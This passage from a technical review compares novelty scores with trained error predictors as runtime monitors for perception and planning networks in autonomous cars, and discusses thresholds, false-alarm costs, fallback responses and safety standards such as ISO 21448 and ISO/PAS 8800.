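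Their comparisons show that much simpler signals can also work. With the larger detector on KITTI, the trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.846. A predictor that used features from a general ImageNet network, and none from the detector, reached 0.831. The number of confident boxes had an AUROC of 0.11, which means it ranked failures and successes mostly in the wrong order. Reversing that score would give 0.89, better than the trained predictor. On Berkeley DeepDrive, the reversed score would reach only 0.64.

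In their companion study of ten-frame windows, Rahman and colleagues gave the predictor features from many layers of the detector. The best result was a true positive rate of 0.953 at 5% false alarms. In that test, the detector was a RetinaNet trained on Berkeley DeepDrive, and the predictor was trained on Waymo images and tested on KITTI.

Both baselines in that study were also error predictors, so comparing them with the main predictor does not show how error predictors perform against novelty scores. One baseline used statistics of the boxes, such as their confidence and size, and the other used features from the detector's last layer. In the setting where the main predictor reached 0.953, the baselines reached 0.080 and 0.380. The highest baseline result was 0.708, in a test on Berkeley DeepDrive where the main predictor reached 0.889.

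The published figures also contain inconsistencies, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. In one row, the predictor finds 95.3% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate, but the false alarm rate for finding 95% is listed as 10.9%, when it should be at most 5%. All twelve results for the baseline with box statistics are the same for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, except that two rows are swapped.

More recent results suggest a smaller benefit from internal features than earlier ones did. Keser and Knoll trained three error predictors to recognise images with at least one missed object. The table gives each predictor's AUROC.

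| Detector and dataset | Confidence values | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, Berkeley DeepDrive | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, Berkeley DeepDrive | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Features from four layers performed best in every row. On Berkeley DeepDrive, the larger and more varied dataset, they improved on confidence values by less than 0.02.

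### An audit of lane mapping

The September 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues compares novelty scores and error predictors on the same images and failure labels. It tests whether errors increase as a network's internal features become less typical, whether a predictor trained on those features can find the errors, and whether the features add information beyond the network outputs available to the car.

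For lane mapping, the monitored model is LaneSegNet, which uses seven cameras. A frame counts as a failure if its average lane error exceeds 0.5 metres. Some monitors use LaneSegNet's camera features, and others use its bird's-eye-view features, which describe the scene from above.

Advani and colleagues compute a novelty score by reducing the features to the 128 directions in which they vary most across the training frames, then fitting a Gaussian mixture. This score is model-based, and the audit does not test input-level scores. The error predictors are small networks trained with failure labels on the same kinds of features.

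| Monitor | Information used | AUROC | Frames flagged | Mean error of the other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | Camera features, whole image | 0.636 | 50% | 0.454 m |
| Novelty score | Camera features, road area | 0.679 | 29% | 0.462 m |
| Novelty score | Bird's-eye-view features | 0.729 | 16% | 0.472 m |
| Error predictor | Bird's-eye-view features | 0.773 | 34% | 0.432 m |
| Error predictor | Camera and bird's-eye-view features | 0.780 | 32% | 0.437 m |
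| Error predictor | Predicted lanes | 0.825 | 33% | 0.429 m |
| Error predictor | Predicted lanes and both kinds of features | 0.811 | 36% | 0.419 m |

Errors increase with novelty, but the same features predict errors better when a monitor is trained on failure labels. With the bird's-eye-view features, this training raises AUROC from 0.729 to 0.773. The last column is less suitable for this comparison because a monitor that flags twice as many frames has more chances to remove bad ones.

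The best predictor with a single source of information used the predicted lane map. Its inputs were 167 properties of the lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, and whether any were duplicates. A map with sudden bends or overlapping lanes is probably wrong, and a monitor can detect these bends and overlaps without access to the network's internal features.

Adding the internal features to the lane properties changed AUROC by −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.008). Over five repetitions with different random starting values, the average change was +0.006. Advani and colleagues also trained the two predictors separately and combined their scores, which raised AUROC by 0.007. If the car rejected the 20% of frames with the highest combined scores, the failure rate among the rest would be 32.78%, compared with 32.86% without the internal features. A small benefit is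 still possible, but a large one is unlikely for predictors of this kind.

### The same audit for a planner

VAD is a path planner, so its failures are planning errors, which may or may not result from perception errors. The audit covers 5,119 frames from nuScenes. In its main test, a frame is a failure if VAD's planned path averages more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or if it leads to a collision that the driver's path avoids. By this definition, 31% of frames are failures.

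The novelty scores performed at or near chance here, with an AUROC of 0.500 on camera features and 0.526 on bird's-eye-view features. An error predictor trained on VAD's internal planning features reached 0.844. This shows that a network's features can strongly indicate failure even when their novelty does not. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the novelty scores used different features from the predictor. They also used averages over the whole scene, which may have hidden local changes.

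The strongest baseline without internal features uses the planned path, the car's motion, and the driving command. The table compares its AUROC with that of the planning features for several definitions of failure.

| Failure | Planning features | Path, motion and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the driver's path, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 2 m from the driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
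| More than 1 m to the side of the driver's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading differs by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touches the edge of the road, unlike the driver's path | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

A baseline that uses the planned path has an advantage when the failure label depends on that path. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two definitions of failure, which also depend on the positions of other road users or the edge of the road. The planning features still did not clearly outperform the baseline, even though it has no access to these positions.

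A weaker baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion. In the main test, a baseline using the car's motion and the command had an AUROC of 0.753, and one using the planned path and the command had 0.815. The planning features beat both, but not the baseline that combined motion, planned path and command.

The audit doesn't show whether a novelty score would improve the best baseline. Advani and colleagues added the internal features rather than a novelty score, and a small network trained on a limited number of failures may not learn to recognise unusual combinations of features. They also tested on ordinary validation data, without deliberately changing the city, weather or camera. Error predictors should do well here, because the test failures resemble those in training.

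### Failures unlike those in training

An error predictor needs labelled failures, and a good detector produces few. The annotations may not cost extra, since developers need annotated images to test the detector anyway. After retraining the detector, they can run it on the same images to get new failure labels.

A novelty score can be trained without examples of failures, but developers may still want some to choose its warning threshold. For example, Advani and colleagues chose their novelty thresholds to maximise the share of failures flagged minus the share of successes flagged, which requires failure labels.

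A more serious concern is that an error predictor may not work on new kinds of failure. In the single-frame study by Rahman and colleagues, moving both networks from KITTI to Berkeley DeepDrive lowered the AUROC of the larger detector's predictor only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The move in the other direction, described earlier, lowered it to 0.59. In the companion study, AUROCs were between 0.86 and 0.93 on datasets that neither the detector nor the predictor was trained on. One reason may be that the predictor was trained on a dataset that was new to the detector, so its training examples included failures under a shift.

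The most direct comparison with novelty scores uses everyday photographs instead of driving images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a YOLOv8 detector misses a person. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of the foundation model DINO. They tested it against three novelty scores computed from the detector's features, with every threshold set for 5% false alarms on familiar images. The table gives the percentage of people the detector finds in the images each monitor accepts.

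| Test images | Error predictor | Nearest neighbours | ViM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 84.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Bad weather | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| Sketches | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 29.8 |

Without a monitor, the detector finds 64.3% of the people in the COCO photographs. The novelty scores raise this by about one point and the error predictor by 20 points. On unfamiliar images, the predictor's average lead over the best novelty score shrinks to 1.4 points, and on sketches two of the novelty scores do better than the predictor. Thresholds set on familiar photographs may cause different false-alarm rates on sketches, so small differences there mean little.

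None of the monitors made the detector's output reliable on unfamiliar images. Even in the sketches that the error predictor accepted, the detector missed about 70% of the people. In bad weather, which is closer to what a car encounters, the predictor kept a three-point lead. Such a lead is not guaranteed, since Becker and colleagues' behaviour monitor failed on glass blur.

### Using both kinds of monitor

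In theory, an error predictor could catch known kinds of failure while a novelty score flags conditions missing from the predictor's training data. There is little evidence so far that this combination works for perception. When Yang and colleagues combined box stability with the Fréchet distance, their estimates of mAP became worse. However, they tested whole datasets, and box stability is not a trained error predictor, so their result does not settle whether the combination would help on single images.

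Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor combines both ideas in one network. Training makes its two sets of features point in similar directions when the detector finds everyone. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so a very unfamiliar image should give a low similarity and trigger a warning. The results on sketches suggest that this safeguard is unreliable.

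In robotics, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score based on a robot's observations with one based on its planned actions, and reports predicting failures earlier and more accurately than its baselines. The scores separated harmless novelty from failure, but the action-based scores generally separated successes from failures less clearly than the observation-based ones. By contrast, in the audit of VAD, outputs were more informative than the novelty of internal features, so developers cannot assume that one source of information is best for every system.

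### A fair test of added value

A fair comparison of monitors uses the same images, failure label and false-alarm rate. The single-frame study by Rahman and colleagues shows how a comparison can mislead when the false-alarm rate isn't fixed. When they moved the larger detector from Berkeley DeepDrive to KITTI, the share of failures that triggered a warning rose from 52% to 81%, although AUROC fell. The predictor probably gave many more warnings in total, including false ones.

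A developer could set up the test as follows:

1. Divide the annotated drives into separate groups for training the detector, training the error predictors, setting thresholds and testing. The novelty score can use the detector's training images.
2. Choose the failure label before computing any scores, for example at least one missed pedestrian within 50 metres.
3. Include cheap baselines, such as confidence, the number of boxes, image brightness and the car's speed, and train a predictor on all of them together.
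4. Set every threshold for the same false-alarm rate, then compare the share of failures found in the test drives. Report the false-alarm rate in those drives too, since it may have changed.
5. Add the novelty score to the best predictor and measure the improvement on the same images, with a confidence interval from resampling whole drives.
6. Repeat the test with one condition, such as night, left out of all training and threshold data. If the detector's training images include night scenes, the novelty score will treat night as familiar.

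The false-alarm rate matters when a car uses two monitors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a daytime and a nighttime test set each contain 1,000 failures and 9,000 successes, and the error predictor has learned only from daytime failures. With a threshold that gives 450 false alarms in each set, it finds 600 failures by day and 300 by night. If the car also warns whenever the novelty score is high, the false alarms rise to 850.

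| Monitor | False alarms in each set | Failures found, day | Failures found, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | 450 | 600 | 300 |
| Error predictor or novelty score | 850 | 650 | 500 |
| Error predictor with a lower threshold | 850 | 700 | 400 |

By day, the developer would find more failures by lowering the error predictor's threshold than by adding the novelty score, although the score seems to help in both sets. At night, the novelty score catches 100 failures that the predictor would miss at the same false-alarm rate. Whether to include the score depends on how often the car will drive in conditions for which the developer has no labelled failures.

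## Using a novelty score as a warning of risk on the road

Most perception errors do not endanger anyone, so a monitor could find many errors and still do little for safety. Risk combines the chance of harm with its severity, whereas recall weights every missed object equally. If a detector misses a parked car 80 metres away in another lane, it still has several seconds to detect the car, and the miss may never matter. If it misses a pedestrian 15 metres ahead at 50 km/h, a fatal collision could follow in about a second.

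### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Average precision also ignores the type and speed of objects, as *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Several recent measures are meant to correct this. *EPSM* (2025), for example, combines how necessary it is to detect an object with how severe a collision with it would be.

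*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows how much such a weighting can change a result. In one KITTI scene, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false positives, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist on a possible collision course. The safety score for the scene is 0 because a collision at the speed involved would probably be fatal.

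Another approach is to measure how an error changes the car's motion. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a missed object by the hardest braking the car would need to respond to it. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at 2.4 m/s² to stop within 40 metres. If it detects a pedestrian only at 15 metres, it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. For false objects, the paper adds up the speed the car loses by slowing down for them.

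Any such weighting is an assumption until someone compares it with accidents. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore checks its measure against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next.

These measures require knowing which objects were actually present, so they are for testing. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a method for use during driving. When a monitor detects a perception failure, the method builds a plausible alternative scene, such as one with an extra pedestrian, and calculates how much riskier the planned path would be in that scene. The car makes a safety manoeuvre only if the added risk is high. A novelty score for the whole image is not enough for this calculation because it does not indicate which object the detector may have missed, or where.

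Developers can test whether a novelty score predicts risk with a failure label that marks only dangerous errors. The score may predict these errors less well than ordinary ones, because the most dangerous error in an image can be missing a pedestrian who covers 0.2% of it.

### Choosing a threshold

Developers have to set a score's threshold before using it in a car, usually from held-out drives in familiar conditions. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, divide normal simulated drives into short windows and take the highest score in each. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve, to these scores and set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal windows should exceed it. With one-second windows, the shares they tried correspond to the following intervals between false alarms.

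| Normal windows above the threshold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds |
| 1% | 100 seconds |
| 0.1% | 17 minutes |
| 0.01% | 2.8 hours |
| 0.001% | 28 hours |

Even the strictest of these thresholds would cause a false alarm almost every day in a car that drives all day. This threshold is also the least certain, because it depends on the far end of the fitted curve. Checking it directly would take well over 28 hours of normal driving, but Grewal and colleagues had three simulated drives in sunshine for this purpose.

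How a monitor combines scores over time should depend on how quickly the danger develops. The maximum over a window reacts to a single unusual frame, so it is fast but sensitive to brief glitches. An average is steadier but slower. Sämann and Gross needed a ten-second average to separate conditions on simulated streets. That might be fast enough for thickening fog, but it is far too slow for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

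A threshold based only on familiar drives limits false alarms but does not show where the network starts to fail. Sikar and Garcez (2024) looked for that point in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* by brightening simulated road images step by step and recording a steering network's error. The network could barely follow the road when they added 80 levels on a 255-level brightness scale, and it no longer steered properly at 120. They propose that the car stop or hand over control beyond such a limit.

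The novelty measure is the overlap between the colour histograms of two images, and it also depends on the scene. After the same increase of 40 levels, the overlap was 0.63 for one pair of images and 0.37 for another. The test covers only one kind of shift, and it used prerecorded images, so a steering error could not put the car in a worse position. The experiment illustrates how to look for a limit, but the limit it found does not apply to a real car.

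### What the alarms are worth

Suppose a car processes 10,000 frames, of which 200 contain a serious perception error. Its monitor catches 60% of these errors and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other frames.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 120 | 80 |
| No serious error | 490 | 9,310 |

The monitor raises 610 alarms, and 120 of them, or 20%, are correct. It misses 80 errors. Among the 9,390 frames without an alarm, the error rate is 0.85%, compared with 2% for all frames.

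The car cannot skip the other 610 frames, because it is still moving while they arrive. This apparently large improvement therefore depends on whether the car's response to the alarm makes the 120 errors harmless. The 80 missed errors may also include the worst ones. If ten of the 200 errors are failures to detect pedestrians in the car's path, a monitor can catch only two of these ten and still catch 60% of all errors.

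At ten frames a second, the 10,000 frames last about 17 minutes, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. The false alarms would probably cluster, for example throughout a tunnel, but a car still could not brake hard for each one.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its own risk. Let *b* be the average harm that it prevents after a correct alarm, and *c* the average harm that it causes after a false one. The net benefit over the 10,000 frames is

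120 · *b* − 490 · *c*

This is positive only if *b* is more than 4.1 times *c*. A stricter threshold might catch 30% of the errors with false alarms on 1% of the other frames. That would give 60 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so *b* would only have to be more than 1.6 times *c*. However, the monitor would miss 140 errors, and the error rate among frames without an alarm would be 1.4%. It therefore makes sense to use a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic responses.

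### Responses and the risks they create

Recording the data for later analysis is the mildest response to a high novelty score. A false alarm then wastes only storage and an analyst's time, but recording does not protect people on the road at that moment.

Slowing down helps even when the car has no information about what is wrong. With a delay of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 21 metres from 40 km/h. A lower speed also gives the detector more time to find a pedestrian. If it never does, the car will not brake, but the impact will be less severe.

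A car can also switch to another sensor or a simpler perception method, but Ferreira and colleagues note that such substitutes are hard to design when the task depends on vision. A laser scanner, for instance, can measure the distance to an obstacle but may not distinguish a pedestrian from another moving object. In practice, cars often default to returning control to a human driver or braking hard. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be dangerous when there is little time to react, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, add that from Level 4 of driving automation, where no human has to be ready to take over, the car must reach a safe state by itself.

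Needless braking endangers the traffic behind. If a car brakes hard from 50 km/h and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the two cars collide unless the gap was at least 21 metres. Perception errors can cause needless braking even in a car without a monitor. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* describes a tracker that reported an object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds although nothing was there. A monitor that gives many false alarms adds another source of needless braking.

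### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines most of these responses. It has two monitors, only one of which measures novelty.

The Function Monitor compares the outputs of several perception networks that use different sensors. It checks only objects inside a safety zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. Disagreements about distant objects do not trigger an alarm, which is a simple way to account for risk. If the networks disagree by more than a limit taken from a hazard analysis, the system excludes the inconsistent network and combines the outputs of the others.

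The Anomaly Monitor computes a novelty score for each camera image, using autoencoders or related networks. When it raises an alarm, the car should stop relying on its neural networks and switch to a fallback method. This method clusters laser scanner points and classifies each cluster by fixed geometric rules, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If it cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can intervene. Either monitor also starts a recording for later retraining.

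Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the Function Monitor, they attached a poster of a car to a box and placed the box on the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the laser network assigned it no vehicle class. When the poster entered the safety zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor could not use a majority vote to determine which was right.

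In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, the car met a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data. The monitor flagged the person, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the perception network was retrained on this recording, it recognised the person at the second encounter, and the monitor raised no alarm.

These tests show that both monitors can trigger a stop in a real car, but Aslam and colleagues report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with the same car without monitors, so it is unclear how many errors the system avoids. They describe the evaluation as qualitative and state that they have not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback method. The fallback may have trouble in this scene, since a person lying down does not look much like an upright cylinder.

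The second encounter also involves a risk, because once the monitor treats people lying on the road as familiar, the car depends on the perception network to find them. If the network recognises the person from the recording, that is weak evidence that it will find someone else, in other clothes, on another road.

### Predicting driving failures

Some researchers test whether a monitor predicts the car leaving the road, not perception errors. Grewal and colleagues did this in the Udacity driving simulator with DAVE-2, a network that computes steering directly from camera images. The 265 failures they studied came from three groups of drives. In two groups, the weather or light differed from the network's sunny training data. In the third, the weather was sunny, but the network was faulty, for instance because it was inadequately trained.

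They compared SelfOracle, a novelty monitor based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, with ensembles of DAVE-2 networks trained from different random starting values. An ensemble raises an alarm when its networks' steering predictions diverge. The table gives the percentage of failures that each monitor predicted and, in brackets, the percentage of its alarms that were correct. All values are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

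| Drives | SelfOracle | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95 (72) | 100 (42) | 100 (100) |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | 84 (44) | 92 (96) | 90 (91) |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 57 (65) | 95 (100) | 93 (98) |

The novelty monitor works well when extreme conditions cause failures, but much worse when the network itself causes them, as one would expect of an input-level score.

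The score still predicted 57% of the failures in familiar sunshine. It predicted 41% of them three seconds ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 82% one second ahead. This timing suggests that the score rises because the car is already drifting off course, which probably gives its camera an increasingly unusual view of the road. If so, the failure has already begun when the score rises, and the warning comes late. At the simulator's speed of 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres in one second and 40 metres in three.

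Grewal and colleagues trained new, fault-free networks for the ensembles and appear to have run these on recordings of drives by the faulty ones. The ensembles' lead therefore does not show that a faulty network's own uncertainty would reveal its fault. For each method, the researchers also report the threshold that worked best on the test drives, which a developer could not have known in advance.

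The summary measure, F₃, gives much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. Monte Carlo dropout with 32 runs scored 76 and SelfOracle 75, although 63% of dropout's alarms were false, compared with 40% of SelfOracle's. This weighting is reasonable if false alarms do little harm, but it would be harder to defend if they made the car brake in traffic.

The recordings show whether an alarm came before a failure, but not whether a response would have prevented it. To test that, researchers have to run the same scenario with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe such a study of simulated aircraft taxiing, in which a combination of four monitors prevented every case of the aircraft leaving the runway. One of the four used input reconstruction, so the result does not show how much a novelty score contributed.

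Forecasting failures can also be useful before a car reaches the road. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) calculate where a simulated car could be in the next moments, pick out near misses, and vary those scenarios slightly to provoke failures. They found 38% more failures than with an existing failure predictor. Their forecasts use the car's possible motion, which is more directly related to risk than an image's novelty.

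### What safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to these monitors. The first is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance rather than by a fault, as when a working detector misses a pedestrian. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. It gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and ISO added a clause on the period after customers start using the function.

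In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) interpret this guidance as requiring manufacturers to monitor cars in use for unknown hazards. Their monitor flags unusual movements of tracked objects for later analysis and does not intervene in the driving. A novelty score suits this purpose well because an alarm can be worth an engineer's attention even when it does not coincide with an error.

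The second document, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by inadequate outputs of an AI system. It also describes properties that developers can use to build a safety argument. UL, a certification company, gives the example of an animal missing from the training data. The animal's presence on the road is the triggering condition, the incomplete data are the underlying cause, and a collision is the hazard.

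The stated scope of both documents is vehicle-level risk, with no mention of a required AUROC or detection rate for a novelty score. Developers have to establish how the score relates to risk themselves. Hodge and colleagues find that researchers often neglect this step and treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". They also observe that most research examines how unfamiliar data affects the network, but not how that in turn affects the vehicle.

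A safety argument that relies on a score would therefore need evidence for each step between the image and the harm:

- a hazard analysis that names the dangerous errors the monitor has to catch, and how early
- the share of those errors it catches at the threshold used in the car, in every condition in which the car may drive
- the rate of false alarms per hour of normal driving, and the harm they cause
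- closed-loop tests of the complete response, with and without the monitor, followed by trials on real roads
- a plan for recording missed hazards in use, and for repeating the tests after retraining.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches more than 90% of dangerous errors, developers need at least 29 independent examples of such errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. To show that it catches more than 99%, they need at least 299, again with none missed. Each example must come from a separate event, and the required number applies to each condition separately.
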